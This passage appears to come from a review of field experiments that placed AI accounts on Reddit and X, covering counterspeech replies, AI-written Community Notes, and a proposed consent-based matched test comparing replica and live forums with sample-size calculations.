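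An earlier Reddit experiment had found that awards made people more active. It used anonymous awards and larger groups, and took place before Reddit overhauled its award system. A field result can therefore go out of date even on the platform where it was found, as Munger's argument about temporal validity implies.

This study provides little evidence about AI participants as conversation partners, because the messages were fixed sentences of at most 100 characters, no language model wrote them, and the accounts didn't discuss anything with the recipients. Oda and colleagues had ethical approval and avoided sensitive topics, but they acted without consent and used mild deception. They decided against collecting more data partly because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone.

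### AI replies to hateful posts

Two older trials on Twitter tested replies written by language models. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) aimed to make hateful posts less popular with readers. Their bot posted 753 replies to Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees, and a person approved each reply beforehand. A randomly chosen control group of hateful tweets got no reply.

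Among hateful tweets that started a discussion and gained at least ten more views, those with an AI reply got 2.7 new likes per 100 new views, 23% fewer than the 3.5 in the control group. Among those that gained at least 100 more views, where an effect would have mattered most, the reduction was 8% and not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant change at either threshold for hateful tweets that were themselves replies, so only one of the four results was significant.

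In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) randomly assigned 2,664 X users who had written hateful posts to get no reply, a generic reply that people had written in advance, or a reply that a language model had tailored to the post. The replies came from accounts designed to look like ordinary users, and either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of hateful posting.

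Over the next two weeks, the generic warnings reduced hate speech, but the tailored AI replies didn't and may have made it worse. Bär and colleagues had thought tailoring might help because a user may not know why a post is offensive. They had also recognised that people might identify a tailored message as AI or find it intrusive, but the experiment doesn't show whether either happened.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because a reply could make onlookers less willing to like a hateful post while annoying the person who posted it. Both trials used models that are now well out of date, but a model that writes better wouldn't necessarily be better at changing the behaviour of someone who resents the reply.

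### AI notes on X

On X, volunteers called Community Notes contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X now also lets outsiders run AI programs that write notes, and it labels those notes as AI-written.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one of these programs from November 2025 to January 2026. The program wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings by 42,521 contributors.

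Contributors gave the AI notes higher ratings. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), the advantage was about 0.10 among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The AI notes therefore did at least as well with each group, but support for the claim that they appealed across the political spectrum comes mostly from neutral and left-leaning raters.

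Despite their ratings, only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. AI programs could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and X's scoring system marks down notes with few ratings. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51.

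To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and the difference in how many qualified for display was no longer statistically significant. Timing is therefore a plausible explanation, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The raters could also see which notes were by AI, so we don't know how the same text would have done without the label.

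An experiment that asked people to compare finished notes could have found the AI's advantage in quality, but it would have missed the delay. It might also have missed a weakness in the AI's judgement about when a note is needed, because researchers who give a model a set of misleading posts have already decided that those posts need correcting. Raters who criticised a note said it wasn't needed in 37% of cases for AI notes and 26% for human ones, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

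X's rules may change quickly, and the results may change with them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents another AI writer and reports that AI sped up note-writing and raised the yield of displayed notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that in February 2026 X also introduced notes that its Grok model drafts and contributors help to revise. According to the headline of a May 2026 article cited by Li and Bakker, eight AI bots write half of all Community Notes. AI participants are therefore already common in this part of X, though they write notes and don't hold conversations.

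### Comparing these results with the replicas

AI comments on r/ChangeMyView earned a delta on about one post in six, while Donkers and Ziegler's AI accounts barely changed opinions about basic income on a replica platform. These results could reflect the same amount of persuasion, measured differently. If 17% of people shifted by half a point on a five-point scale and nobody else moved, the average shift would be 0.17 × 0.5, or 0.085 points, which is within the range of small shifts that Donkers and Ziegler found in five of their six conditions. Unlike people who post on r/ChangeMyView, their participants also hadn't chosen the topic or asked anyone to challenge them, and they got no replies.

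Chakraborty and colleagues' students wrote about as much with AI agents on the replica platform as without them, and Oda and colleagues' awards didn't increase activity on Reddit. These engagement results seem to agree, but we can conclude little from that because both studies could have missed a modest effect and their treatments were very different. The students got replies to what they had written, while the Reddit users got a badge. The students also had to stay for six minutes to earn course credit, whereas Reddit users could ignore the award and leave.

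In Vuk and colleagues' experiment, an AI label made no clear difference to how many arguments people raised. On Reddit, users were less likely to answer a bot that was openly labelled. These results may not conflict, because a person can use a bot's argument without replying to it, and may see no point in thanking a program for an award.

The evidence on suspicion is just as hard to compare. Most students in Chakraborty and colleagues' study suspected an AI, while reportedly nobody on r/ChangeMyView raised the possibility. But the students had read a warning and then answered a direct question, whereas the Reddit users got neither.

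Bär and colleagues came a little closer to a matched pair. Before their field experiment, they surveyed 500 people online, who were equally likely to recognise warnings written by people and by a language model as warnings. On X, only the generic warnings reduced hate speech. But the survey measured whether people understood the messages, while the field experiment measured how users behaved afterwards. The results show that a message can pass a sensible check and still not work. Nobody tried the warnings in a replica, so we can't conclude that one would have given the wrong answer.

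### A matched test

A matched test would use the same AI agent, topic and outcome in both a replica and a live community that has agreed to take part. Vuk and colleagues' bot for adding missing arguments is a good candidate. It still worked when labelled as an AI moderator, so the test wouldn't need deception.

The researchers would first ask a forum's moderators and members for permission. A notice at the top of the forum would explain the study and its dates. The bot would be labeled as AI, claim no personal experience and make no guesses about anyone's background. Members could hide its posts and keep their own comments out of the data. Condom-Tibau and colleagues list informed choice, with a real way to opt out, among the conditions of ethical research on social media.

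People in the replica would get the same notice as people on the real platform, which largely removes the worry that consent spoils realism. Consent might change how people treat the bot, but it would do so in both places, so it couldn't easily explain a difference between them.

Members who volunteer would be randomly assigned to discuss the topic either on the forum or in the replica. In each place, a random half of the threads would get the bot. A further group of paid strangers would use the replica, as in most existing experiments. Suppose the bot's effect, in standard deviations, turned out as follows (these numbers are invented):

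| Participants | Place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paid strangers | Replica | 0.40 |
| Forum members | Replica | 0.30 |
| Forum members | Live forum | 0.20 |

The effect in the bottom row is half the size of the effect in the top row. Half of that drop comes from studying different people and half from changing the setting. If the researchers had only those two rows, they might have attributed the whole drop to the replica.

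Everything else should stay the same. The researchers would use one saved version of the model throughout, with the same instructions and the same rule for when it posts. Threads would run during the same weeks and stay open for the same number of days. The bot's messages would be removed, and people who don't know where a thread came from or whether it had a bot would count the different arguments each participant made.

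Some differences would remain. On the forum, a person who learns an argument in a thread with the bot could repeat it in a thread without one, which would make the bot's effect look smaller. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe such spillovers as a general difficulty of experiments on live platforms. Limiting each volunteer to one thread on the topic would reduce spillovers. Members assigned to the replica would also have to stay out of the forum's threads on that topic until the study ended.

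Before collecting data, the researchers would register the direction and size of the effect they expect. Older laboratory research suggests that the effect on the forum will be about half as large as in the replica. They might predict that the bot will increase the number of arguments in both places, and that the forum effect will be between 25% and 100% of the replica effect. They should also say in advance what would count as failure. A forum effect clearly below zero would mean that the replica gave the wrong direction. If the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or the predicted size, the researchers should report the result as inconclusive.

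Precision is the main obstacle. Let N be the number of forum members in each place, with half of them in threads with the bot. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is:

√(8 × D ÷ N)

D, the design effect, corrects for clustering in threads. With ten volunteers per thread and an intraclass correlation of 0.03, as in Vuk and colleagues' second experiment, D is 1.27. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the study needs a standard error no larger than that difference divided by 2.8.

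| Effect in the replica | Expected effect on the forum | Members needed in each place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.075 | About 14,200 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | About 2,000 |

The top row uses the effect that Vuk and colleagues found for their labelled AI moderator. Few forums could supply more than 28,000 volunteers for one topic. Testing only whether the bot has a positive effect on the forum would still take about 7,100 people at that effect size.

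Looking for a stronger treatment first would be more practical. Researchers could try several versions of the bot in a replica and choose one with an effect of about 0.4. They would then have to measure that effect again with new participants, because chance usually inflates the best result from a first round.

Even a successful test would apply most directly to communities that agree to host an AI account, which probably like the idea more than most communities do. Researchers could repeat the test in forums where the vote was close to see whether the bot does worse there, but they couldn't ethically run it in a forum that voted no.
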